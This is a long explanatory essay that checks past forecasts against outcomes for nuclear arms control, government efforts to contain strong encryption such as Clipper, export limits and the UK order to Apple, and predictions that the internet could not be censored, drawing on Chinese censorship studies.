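The novelist and former government scientist C. P. Snow made the starkest public forecast, in a speech to American scientists in December 1960. His forecast was conditional, though people often remember it as a flat prediction of nuclear war within ten years. In the published text, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, Snow offered a choice between a restriction of nuclear arms, beginning "just as a token" with an agreement to stop tests, and a disaster that he called a certainty. Without an agreement on tests, he said, the arms race would accelerate, and China and "several other states" would have stocks of bombs within six years at most. Within ten years at most, some of those bombs would be "going off".

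China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, but no other new country had one by the end of 1966. By the end of 1970, nobody had used a nuclear weapon since Nagasaki, and none had exploded by accident. Aircraft carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, scattering plutonium, but neither crash caused a nuclear explosion.

Neither of Snow's two alternatives had come about by 1970. The test ban of August 1963 arguably met his condition, since he had asked only for a token agreement on tests, but the restriction of arms that it was meant to begin did not follow in time. Both superpowers went on testing underground, and in 1970 the world had roughly 38,000 warheads, with no treaty limiting any of them.

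Snow based the certainty on the statistical argument that, given enough weapons in enough hands, some will eventually explode. That is true if the yearly risk stays above some fixed level and there is no deadline. But for an explosion within ten years to be 95 percent likely, the yearly risk would have to be about 26 percent, and Snow gave no evidence that it was anywhere near that high. His underlying worry is harder to dismiss, because even a yearly risk of 1 percent would have left about an even chance of getting from 1960 to 2026 without an explosion.

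### The pessimism of the 1980s

Independent experts were most pessimistic just before the arms race reversed. Yusuf finds that most observers in the 1980s foresaw a relentless arms race. In 1981 the American scholar Michael Nacht predicted stronger competition, more sophisticated battlefield warheads, and mobile missiles that would be harder to find. Others feared that both sides would give commanders advance authority to launch, though the book Yusuf cites for this dates from 1977.

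Nacht's forecast held for about five years. The Soviet Union did deploy mobile ICBMs from 1985, but the total number of warheads began to fall after 1986, and in 1991 both sides started to withdraw most of their battlefield weapons. Official forecasts in the same period overestimated Soviet modernisation. Yusuf reproduces a CIA comparison in which the agencies had projected that 93 percent of the Soviet strategic force would be modernised by 1985, while the actual figure was 56 percent.

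Michael Mandelbaum did better in 1983. He predicted a middle path between nuclear war and disarmament, in which the superpowers would keep their weapons and go on deterring each other. He gave no numbers, so his forecast was consistent with both 70,000 warheads and 12,000. But he rejected Snow's 1960 assumption that the race must end in either agreement or catastrophe.

### What the treaties limited

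The superpowers signed their first agreements while the arsenals were still growing, and each agreement left some part of the competition free.

| Agreement | What it limited | What it left free | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests | Still in force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences, to two sites each and from 1974 one | Offensive missiles | United States withdrew in 2002 |
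| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Warheads per missile | Expired in 1977 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Missiles on ships and aircraft | Ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 long-range warheads each, by the treaty's counting rules | Short-range and stored warheads | Expired in 2009 |
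| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Short-range and stored warheads | Expired in February 2026 |

The treaty on missile defences stopped a race that many expected. Yusuf reports that American estimates in the late 1960s ran as high as 7,000 Soviet defensive launchers. After the treaty, the Soviet Union kept one system of about 100 launchers around Moscow. The estimate of 7,000 was probably inflated, as earlier missile estimates had been, so the treaty probably accounts for only part of the difference. But both governments gave up a kind of weapon they knew how to build, because each saw that its own defences would lead the other to add missiles.

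The 1972 limits worked much less well. They capped launchers, which could be counted from space, but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides were learning to fit several. According to Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), the American ICBM force carried about 2,200 warheads by the mid-1970s, and the Soviet Union was adding about 500 a year to its own. A follow-on agreement in 1979 limited multiple warheads only moderately.

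The agreements of 1987 and 1991 were different because they made both sides destroy or retire weapons. The INF Treaty eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991 and let each side send inspectors to the other's territory, which Moscow had refused for decades. Its limits were also simple to check because a single missile of a banned type was a violation.

The world had about 300 nuclear warheads in 1950, nearly all of them American. The total peaked at more than 70,000 in 1986, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts it at about 12,187 in January 2026, a fall of more than four-fifths. Voronoi, a data-graphics site, reports that the United States peaked at more than 31,000 warheads in the late 1960s and the Soviet Union at more than 40,000 in the mid-1980s. The American total therefore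 fell for nearly twenty years before any treaty required it, mostly because the military retired old short-range and air-defence weapons.

### The lapse of the last limits

Russia suspended its part in New START in February 2023, which ended inspections and data exchanges, but promised to respect the treaty's limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did the same. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reports that the treaty then expired without a replacement. This left the two largest arsenals without a binding limit for the first time since the early 1970s, apart from brief gaps between treaties.

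The two arsenals are still close to equal:

| January 2026 estimates | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 1,796 | About 1,700 |
| In reserve | 2,604 | About 1,930 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,020 | About 1,300 |

The Russian figures come from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) and the American ones from The Washington Times (2026), which reported estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The deployed totals exceed 1,550 partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. The United States declared 1,419 warheads under those rules in March 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*.

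The number of usable nuclear weapons is now growing, although the world total is still falling. Kristensen and Korda put military stockpiles, which exclude retired warheads, at 9,745 in January 2026, about 130 more than a year earlier. According to SIPRI, the total is falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads, and new ones may soon enter stockpiles faster than old ones leave. Both countries are modernising their forces, and SIPRI expects their arsenals to grow. A kind of missile that the INF Treaty banned has also returned. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists attributes 72 warheads to Russia's Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile that it dates to 2024.

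A new race would also involve China, which has been expanding its arsenal quickly. American officials have long wanted China in any new treaty, but it has refused to join while its stockpile is a fraction of the American and Russian ones. The regularly updated *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, still attributes about 86 percent of the world's warheads to Russia and the United States.

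### The score before and after 1986

| Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee, 1949: better than even chance of a hydrogen bomb in five years | American test in 1952 | Came true |
| Strauss and Truman, 1949–50: the Soviets would not hold back | Soviet tests in 1953 and 1955 | Came true, though American restraint was never tried |
| Intelligence estimate, 1957: 500 Soviet ICBMs by about mid-1961 | Four | Failed |
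| Snow, 1960: several new nuclear states by 1966 and explosions by 1970, without restraint | China only, and no explosions outside tests | Failed, unless the 1963 treaty met his condition |
| Nacht, 1981: a more intense race | Growth to 1986, then decline | Came true in part |
| Mandelbaum, 1983: neither war nor disarmament | Both sides still deter each other with far fewer weapons | Came true |
| "The race cannot be stopped", 1950–86 | From about 300 warheads to more than 70,000 | Came true for arsenals, failed for missile defences |
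| "The race cannot be stopped", 1987–2026 | From about 70,000 warheads to about 12,000 | Failed for numbers, came true for modernisation |

A forecast made in 1950 that the superpowers' combined nuclear arsenal would keep growing would have been right for 36 years. By the time it failed, the two countries had tens of thousands of warheads.

The decline after 1986 is less clear evidence about whether the race could be stopped. The Soviet collapse explains only part of it, because Mikhail Gorbachev's government chose to restrain itself before it lost the power to compete. The two sides signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 and START I in July 1991, both before the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. The collapse and Russia's poverty in the 1990s then made the cuts much deeper than the treaties alone required. In Richardson's terms, fear fell and the burden rose at about the same time,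 and the record doesn't show how much each contributed to the decline.

Some cuts were also made without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and most overseas bases, and Gorbachev answered with similar steps eight days later. Neither side could fully verify the other's cuts. The exchange was close to what the advisers of 1949 had hoped an American example might achieve, but it happened when the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted to respond.

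The period since February 2026 cannot be scored yet. SIPRI's latest counts are from January, before the last limits expired.

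## Forecasts that strong encryption could not be contained

Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can unscramble them. Unlike a nuclear bomb, it needs no scarce material. Anyone with a computer can run it, and mathematicians published the main ideas in the 1970s. By the early 1990s many programmers thought no government could control it. American officials disagreed and spent most of the decade trying to do so.

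### Why published mathematics looked impossible to control

Traditional ciphers use the same secret key to lock and unlock a message, so two people have to share the key before they can write to each other securely. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to avoid this, called public-key encryption. Each person publishes one key and keeps another secret. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the secret key unlocks it.

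In the RSA system, which followed a year later, the public key consists of a number n, which is the product of two secret primes, and a second number e. The sender turns a message m into

c = mᵉ mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The recipient gets the message back with a secret number d, since m = cᵈ mod n. With n = 33 (3 × 11), e = 3 and d = 7, the message 4 becomes 31, because 4³ is 64 and 64 leaves a remainder of 31. Raising 31 to the seventh power and dividing by 33 leaves 4 again. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily work out d. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to recover them from n with an ordinary computer.

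The forecasters expected control to fail partly because anyone can copy a program, like the files of an openly released AI model, at almost no cost. Faster computers also help the person hiding a message more than the person trying to read it. Each extra bit in an ordinary cipher's key doubles the number of keys a code-breaker has to try but adds little work for the user.

### The forecasts of 1988 to 1996

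In 1988 Timothy May, a physicist who had retired from the chip maker Intel, predicted in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* that ten more years of faster computers would make his ideas "economically feasible and essentially unstoppable". He expected encryption to let people trade and sign contracts without knowing each other's names, which would change how far governments could tax and regulate them. He also predicted that the state would try to halt the technology by citing concerns about drug dealers, tax evaders and national security, and he admitted that many of these concerns would be valid.

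The best example for this argument was Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email that Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released in June 1991. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. In 1993 Zimmermann told a House subcommittee that trying to stop the technology was like trying to legislate the tides and the weather. American law treated strong encryption as a munition, so federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in January 1996. According to a pseudonymous post by Decius (1996), *NRC crypto breifing*, an audience member at a briefing that November complained that the government had failed to prosecute Zimmermann and said PGP was "military strength, and it's out there!"

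*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) made a more cautious forecast. Congress had requested the study from the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. The study committee, which included former officials, judged that widespread private use of encryption was inevitable in the long run because the technology was useful and hard for governments to control, but it gave no date.

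The committee still favored some controls. It recommended that no law bar Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption, and that export controls be "progressively relaxed but not eliminated". Gilmore (1996) reproduced the recommendations in *NRC Cryptography Report*, posted to a mailing list the day the committee's report appeared.

### What officials tried instead

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed for encrypting telephone calls. It relied on key escrow, in which someone other than the user holds a copy of the key. Each chip had its own key K, and the government kept it as two pieces, K₁ and K₂, with

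K = K₁ ⊕ K₂

Here ⊕ compares the two pieces bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Either piece alone reveals nothing about K. Two federal agencies would each hold one piece, and investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could ask for both.

Critics thought it absurd that Clipper was voluntary, since criminals could buy something else. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer, answered in *Wired* in 1994 that criminals tend to use the same equipment as everyone else. He argued that if the government bought enough escrowed telephones to make them the standard, most criminals would end up with them too. He accepted that a careful spy could get unbreakable encryption, but the aim was to control what ordinary people used by default.

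The limits on exports had a similar effect. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, the State Department's munitions rules covered encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits until 1996. The Commerce Department then took over and allowed exports of 56-bit products if the manufacturer submitted a plan to build products with key recovery, a successor to key escrow. The permission was to last two years, until January 1999.

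The difference between these lengths is larger than it looks:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits (export limit before 1996) | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits (allowed from late 1996, with a plan) | 72,000 trillion | 2.3 years |
| 80 bits (Clipper) | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |
| 128 bits (common in strong products) | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years |

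In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000 and tried about 90 billion keys a second. By then, even keys at the longer export limit offered little protection against a well-funded attacker.

The main forecast on the government's side came from Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, who told the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 1997 that widespread strong encryption without key recovery "ultimately will devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism". He expected drug lords, spies and terrorists to plan their crimes with impunity. That September the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would have required encryption products sold inside the United States to give investigators access, but it never became law.

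### Why the American controls gave way

Clipper failed first, mainly because hardly anyone outside government wanted it. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the American government held. The NSA kept the cipher secret, so outside experts could not check it freely. The administration adopted Clipper as a government standard in February 1994, but Baker's plan depended on private buyers, and they did not follow. That June the public learned that Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, had found a flaw that let users keep the chip's encryption while defeating the escrow.

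The export rules were also hard to defend in court. In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn tested them by requesting rulings on a cryptography textbook with complete programs printed in it and on a diskette containing the same programs. Officials ruled that the book could be exported freely but the diskette needed a licence, and Karn sued. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, argued that the First Amendment protected his right to publish encryption code. A federal appeals panel agreed with him in May 1999, by two votes to one, but the full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the court could decide. In April 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment covers source code. These cases put pressure on the government, but no final judgment struck down the controls.

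Companies argued that export limits mostly took sales from American firms, because foreign firms were already selling encryption. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a December 1997 survey had found. The industry had paid for the study, and a count of products does not show how many people used them. At least 167 of the products, about a fifth, used one of five strong ciphers, and this is the most relevant figure for judging whether strong encryption had escaped control.

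The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that a Senate committee approved a bill on encryption exports in 1999, but Congress went no further with it. That September the administration announced that it would simplify the rules. New regulations followed on 14 January 2000, allowing companies to export most retail products with keys of any length after a single government review.

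According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report*, the government still reviewed products before sale, required reports afterwards and could examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armies and "nations of concern". This arrangement was close to what the National Research Council had recommended in 1996. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* says the 1999 count "arguably" helped bring about the change, but this is hard to test because the lawsuits and the industry's lobbying came at the same time.

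### What a determined user could get

The claim that encryption "could never be controlled" is strongest for someone willing to look for it. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated the earlier exercise seventeen years later:

| | Hoffman and colleagues, 1999 | Schneier and colleagues, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Products from outside the United States | 805 | 546 |
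| Countries they came from | 35 | 54 |
| American products | Not part of the count | 319 |
| What the researchers counted | Hardware and software made abroad | Every product they could find anywhere |

The drop from 805 to 546 does not mean that encryption had become harder to get, because neither team had a complete list of products to draw on. Schneier and colleagues also found very few of the earlier products still on the market. A law in one country would have done little to remove the 546 foreign products, of which 44 percent were free and about a third were open source, meaning that anyone could read and copy the code.

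Few governments tried to stop their own citizens from using encryption. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999*, a world survey by a coalition of campaign groups, found strong domestic controls in only a small number of countries, mostly ones with little respect for human rights. The record shows that export limits could not keep encryption from a determined user abroad, but it is weaker evidence about a ban on use with heavy penalties, since most democracies never tried one.

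This part of the claim came true. PGP had made strong encryption available to skilled users around the world by the mid-1990s, well before the United States relaxed its rules.

### What most people used

Ordinary users took much longer. In 1999 Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve people PGP and 90 minutes to sign and encrypt an email. Only four managed it, and three sent the secret message without encrypting it. The program was free and legal for all of them, so export controls did not cause their difficulties.

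But the controls did slow adoption elsewhere. In the late 1990s Netscape offered a 128-bit browser to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. Many companies preferred to sell one version everywhere, and it had to be weak enough to export. The National Research Council found that export rules had thus reduced the supply of strong products inside the United States, where strong encryption was legal.

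Many web servers and browsers kept supporting weak "export-grade" encryption after the export limits ended, so that they could communicate with old software. In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK, and in May another called Logjam. Each let an attacker on the network force some modern browsers and websites to use 512-bit public keys from the export era, which were breakable by then. (Public keys have to be much longer than ordinary keys to give the same protection.) David Adrian and colleagues, who found Logjam, reported that 8.4 percent of the most popular million sites using secure connections were vulnerable to it. Officials had wanted a weakness that American intelligence could exploit in foreign products, but fifteen years after the limits ended, anyone with a modest budget could exploit it, including against Americans.

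Encryption became normal once companies turned it on for everybody. Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance in 2013 gave them a commercial reason to do so. In April 2016, WhatsApp, which had about a billion users, finished introducing end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient hold the keys. In Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action*, a lawyer for the campaign group Privacy International calls WhatsApp the world's largest provider of end-to-end encrypted services. The share of web pages loaded over an encrypted connection also rose, from 58 percent in June 2017 to 81 percent in February 2020, according to Let's Encrypt, a charity that issues free website certificates.

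WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for all its users in 2016, 25 years after PGP appeared. Export controls can explain some of the delay up to 2000, but much less of the next sixteen years. Bad design, low demand and business models that relied on reading users' data probably mattered more. The forecast of widespread use came true, but about two decades later than the optimists of the early 1990s would have expected. That use also came to depend on a few large companies, which governments can pressure much more easily than they can recall copies of a free program. Governments can also block an app, as several have done.

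### What the police could still read

Freeh feared that May was right to expect encryption to put much of life beyond the reach of the state. American courts began collecting figures on encrypted wiretaps in 2001, but until 2012 no agency reported that encryption had stopped it from reading intercepted communications. That year, judges authorised more than 3,000 wiretaps. Officials encountered encryption in 15 of them and could not read four. These figures understate the problem, because police are unlikely to seek a wiretap they expect to be useless. They also date from before encryption became the default.

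Larger police figures also warrant caution. In 2017 the FBI said encryption had kept it out of nearly 7,800 phones in a year. In 2018 it admitted it had counted many phones more than once, and the *Washington Post* reported the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Even by that lower estimate, there were many investigations in which the FBI had a warrant but could not get the evidence.

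Police have made up for much of this loss by other lawful means. End-to-end encryption hides what people say but often leaves records of who contacted whom. Messages are also unencrypted on the recipient's phone, and many people store backups with a company that holds the keys. In 2020 French police, with a court's authorization, got into EncroChat, an encrypted phone service with about 60,000 users. European authorities reported that the messages had led to more than 6,500 arrests by June 2023. In another operation, the FBI secretly ran its own encrypted phone company and sold the devices to criminals.

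Some governments legally require companies to help the authorities investigate encrypted communications. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), Indian rules from 2021 require large messaging services to be able to identify who first sent a message when a court or authorised official orders it, without handing over the content. Chinese law goes further and requires telecom and internet companies to give the authorities technical interfaces and help with decryption.

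The claim that encryption would put criminals generally out of reach of the police has so far proved wrong. American police lost some evidence, but crime in the United States fell over the fifteen years after Freeh's warning, and large surveillance operations continued. Falling crime has many causes, so the EncroChat arrests are better evidence that police could still investigate people who used encryption.

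The named forecasts can now get a verdict each:

| Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| May, 1988: "essentially unstoppable" within ten years | Strong encryption was available worldwide by 1998, but states still tax and regulate most trade | Came true in part |
| Zimmermann, 1993: stopping it is like legislating the weather | Copies spread abroad, and most export limits ended in 2000 | Came true for availability |
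| Clinton administration, 1993: Clipper could become the standard | Few private buyers | Failed |
| National Research Council, 1996: widespread private use in the long run | Billions of people use encryption by default | Came true |
| Freeh, 1997: police unable to fight crime without key recovery | Police lost some evidence but kept other sources | Failed so far |

### The British order to Apple

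A British order to Apple shows how much a government can do when encryption depends on a large company. Apple normally holds the keys to its customers' iCloud backups and photos, and can hand over the contents when a court requires it. If a customer turns on a setting called Advanced Data Protection, only their devices hold the keys to most of this data, so Apple cannot hand it over in readable form.

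Press reports in February 2025 said that the British government had secretly given Apple a "technical capability notice" the month before. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, such a notice can require a company to keep the ability to help investigators. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, a court filing later confirmed that the order would have applied to iCloud customers anywhere in the world. Apple stopped offering its end-to-end encryption setting to new customers in the United Kingdom rather than build a way into the encrypted data. As a result, Apple held those customers' encryption keys.

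The American government objected to the order. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. According to the tribunal's judgment on the case (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that October on a new order, which the British government had issued in September. Other reports said the new order covered only British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first legal challenge because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

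On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed for the first time that the government had given Apple a technical capability notice. The government had argued that even admitting this would damage national security. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the judges inferred that the government had authorised the briefings behind some of the press reports, so its enemies would learn little new from confirmation. The judges did not decide whether the notice is lawful. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the hearing on that question should take place in the first half of 2027. A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice simply requires Apple to maintain its existing ability to help the police.

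Two days after the ruling, new British customers still could not turn the setting on. Existing users would eventually have to turn it off to keep using their accounts, but Apple had set no deadline. Tsai (2026), in *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK*, wonders whether Apple will ever enforce this requirement. Apple's messages and video calls remain end-to-end encrypted, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*, and the setting is still available in most of the world.

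The order has therefore limited one product in one country. Whether it helps the police depends on what criminals do next, and forecasts differ on this. In 2016 Bruce Schneier said in *International Encryption Product Survey Finds 546 Non-US Products from 54 Countries* that criminals and terrorists would move to foreign alternatives, while innocent people who knew no better would lose their protection. Two technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew that access existed. Baker had said something similar about Clipper. EncroChat's customers sought out special phones, which supports Schneier's forecast, but many other criminals use ordinary apps. No published figures show how many people left iCloud because of the order, so neither forecast can be judged yet.

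### The European proposal to scan messages

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services, including those with end-to-end encryption, to scan for child sexual abuse material. A service that cannot read its users' messages could comply only by checking them on the user's device before encryption or after decryption, a method called client-side scanning. Critics called the proposal "Chat Control".

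Governments spent years looking for a version of the proposal that enough of them would accept. The European Parliament excluded encrypted messages from its position in November 2023. In October 2025 Denmark, then chairing the member states' negotiations, proposed dropping compulsory scanning, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*. Some companies were already scanning unencrypted messages voluntarily under a temporary exemption from privacy law. The exemption expired on 3 April 2026, and in July the EU reinstated it until 3 April 2028. The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection* reports that the reinstated exemption excludes messaging services that use end-to-end encryption.

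France accepted this exclusion with regret. In a statement published by the Council of the EU (2026), it called the wording very broad and said the law should not pre-empt an expert group due to propose a technical plan on encryption in November.

The negotiations over a permanent law then seemed to be moving the same way. By late November the negotiators had provisionally left out encrypted content, and the main dispute was over unencrypted messages. Parliament wanted searches limited to specific suspects and approved in advance, while at least nine governments wanted companies to be free to look for known and new images and for adults grooming children.

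A leaked document dated 1 December reopened the question of encryption. The German site netzpolitik.org reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that Ireland, then chairing the talks, had proposed removing explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning. More than 600 scientists from 34 countries urged the negotiators to reject untargeted scanning and argued, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*, that inspecting a message before encryption defeats the purpose of encrypting it. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection group, maintains that the technology for matching known images works and protects privacy.

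A law that required client-side scanning would change the apps that most people use, as Clipper's designers had hoped to do with telephones, but old copies of free encryption programs would still work. Negotiators met on 2 December without settling the matter and planned to finish on 8 December. If they fail, the temporary law, which excludes encrypted messages, will stay in force until April 2028.

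## Forecasts that internet content could not be censored

A website or social media post has to reach strangers, so a government has many more places to interfere with it than with an encrypted message, which has to reach only one person. Even so, many of the people who built the internet expected in the 1990s that censorship would fail, and by 2000 President Bill Clinton was joking about attempts to censor the internet.

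### Where the best-known forecasts came from

"The Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it" is probably the most repeated forecast about the internet. Its author is John Gilmore, a programmer who co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Quote Investigator's *Quote Origin* (2021) traces the line to the critic Howard Rheingold's book *The Virtual Community*, published in September 1993, which credits Gilmore. O'Toole (2021), in *Quote*, points out that the book came out two months before the magazine article that the *Yale Book of Quotations* gives as the source.

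Gilmore was talking about Usenet, a system of discussion groups in which each computer passed messages on to others. In *John Gilmore*, a 2007 Giganews interview, he explained that if a site has three incoming news feeds and some messages are censored from one, they still arrive through the other two. The same happens if that feed loses messages because of a full disk.

Journalists soon applied the idea to the whole internet. In December 1993, TIME's *First Nation in Cyberspace* traced the network's design to a 1964 plan for military communications that could survive a nuclear attack, and concluded that "you couldn't destroy it if you tried". In April 1994, Rheingold wrote in *The Observer* that censoring the net was becoming technically impossible.

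John Perry Barlow, a former lyricist for the Grateful Dead and another founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, turned the idea into a political forecast. In a 1994 *Wired* article, he suggested that the network's design might make constitutional protection of free speech unnecessary. In February 1996, President Clinton signed a law restricting indecent material online, and Barlow responded the next day with an email from Davos.

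Barlow (1996) addressed *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, a manifesto sent by email, to the world's governments. He accused China, Germany, France, Russia, Singapore, Italy and the United States of "erecting guard posts at the frontiers of Cyberspace". He thought these might work "for a small time", but not once digital media covered the world. He reasoned that anyone can copy an idea without limit at no cost, and that people online have no bodies for a government to coerce. He conceded that governments would still rule people's bodies offline.

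In a speech at Johns Hopkins University on 8 March 2000, Clinton said that China was trying to crack down on the internet and wished it good luck, calling the effort "sort of like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall" (Clinton 2000, *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*). Like Kennedy in 1963, he made his forecast while arguing for a policy, in this case that Congress should give China permanent normal trade status as it joined the World Trade Organization.

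Clinton's reasoning was mainly economic. China would end its tariffs on information technology by 2005, which would make computers and phones cheaper. The number of internet addresses in China had risen from 2 million to 9 million in a year, and he expected it to pass 20 million in 2000. He also expected people to leave the state-owned firms that had provided their jobs, schools, clinics and shops, and then to demand more say in politics.

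Clinton said that joining the WTO did not guarantee political reform. A week earlier, in *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate*, he had admitted that nobody knew what China would be like in twenty years. But in the same speech he called the internet "inevitably" an instrument of human liberty, in China too, as long as America kept reaching out. Congress approved the trade status that year and China joined the WTO in December 2001, so his condition was met and the forecast can be judged.

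### Why extra routes were not enough

Gilmore's argument holds when different people control the routes. If each of k feeds independently drops a message with probability p, the chance that all of them drop it is pᵏ. If p is 50 percent, three feeds lose one message in eight, and ten feeds lose about one in a thousand. But if one authority gives every feed the same order, the chance stays at 50 percent however many feeds there are. A government that licenses all the companies carrying traffic across its border can give such an order.

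In a note that Quote Investigator reproduces, Gilmore acknowledged that the internet's routing recovers if someone shuts down a whole node but does not redirect traffic around selective censorship. A filter that discards a few forbidden pages leaves the connection working, so nothing triggers rerouting.

A month before his manifesto, Barlow described an early case of such control in *Thinking Locally, Acting Globally* (1996). He wrote that a prosecutor in Munich had told CompuServe, then the second largest online service, that it was breaking Bavarian law by carrying sexual discussion groups. CompuServe could not remove them for Germans alone, so it removed them for about 4 million subscribers in 140 countries. Barlow answered, correctly, that subscribers could find the same groups by switching to another service. He also saw that large companies, which most people later came to depend on,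 would give in to such pressure more easily than scattered activists.

Some observers were sceptical from the start. In *net.wars* (1997), the journalist Wendy Grossman thought it unlikely that anyone would allow Barlow's sovereign cyberspace. *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) was the fullest early correction. In it, the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argued that a government rarely needs to reach a foreign publisher, because it can pressure the companies and people within its borders that the publisher and its readers rely on.

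Their main example was a French lawsuit over Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo's American auction site. In 2000 the court ordered Yahoo to block French users from these sales. Yahoo protested that this was technically impossible, but experts told the court that the company could identify about 70 percent of French users from their internet addresses. Yahoo had a subsidiary in France, so it risked losses there if it disobeyed. In January 2001 it banned the items from its auctions altogether, though it said the court order was not the reason.

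Governments have since used many such points of control:

| Point of control | Example |
|---|---|
| Access providers | China filters foreign traffic at a few state-controlled gateways |
| Platforms | Chinese law makes companies responsible for deleting their users' forbidden posts |
| App stores | In 2017 Apple removed 674 apps for getting past blocks from its Chinese store |
| Payments | In 2002 Citibank agreed with New York's attorney general to refuse card payments to gambling sites |
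| People | In 2005 China sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison after Yahoo supplied data about his email account |

Shi had emailed a summary of the censors' instructions to a website abroad. The message arrived, but he went to prison for sending it. Barlow's concession that governments still ruled people's bodies was therefore a large one, because every message online has an author who is physically somewhere.

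### What censors delete and what readers look for

Some banned content has always got through China's internet controls. In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts explains why the controls work anyway. She distinguishes three mechanisms: fear of punishment; friction, which makes information slower or harder to get; and flooding, which buries it under other material.

Friction works because people look for a blocked article only if it seems worth the trouble. Most people attach little value to any one political article, so even a small inconvenience deters them. Scholars, exporters and dissidents value blocked information more and are willing to make the effort. This suits the government, because a barrier that some people can get around provokes less anger and harms the economy less than a total ban. The government needs to control only what most people see, whereas Clinton's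 comparison with Jell-O assumed that it had to control everything.

The censors are also selective about what they delete. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, built a system that downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before the censors could act. They later checked which posts had disappeared. They collected about 3.7 million posts from the first half of 2011 and estimated that censors removed about 13 percent.

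The Harvard team compared the share of posts deleted during sudden bursts of discussion with the share deleted on the same topic at other times. According to figures compiled by Lantern, which makes software for getting past censorship, the share deleted rose by 27 percentage points on average when an event might lead to collective action, such as a protest. It fell by 1 point for policy debates and by 4 points for other news. During collective-action events, censors deleted about 80 percent of posts, whether they criticised or supported the state. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* gives the example of the artist Ai Weiwei's arrest in April 2011, when posts about him surged and deletions also rose sharply.

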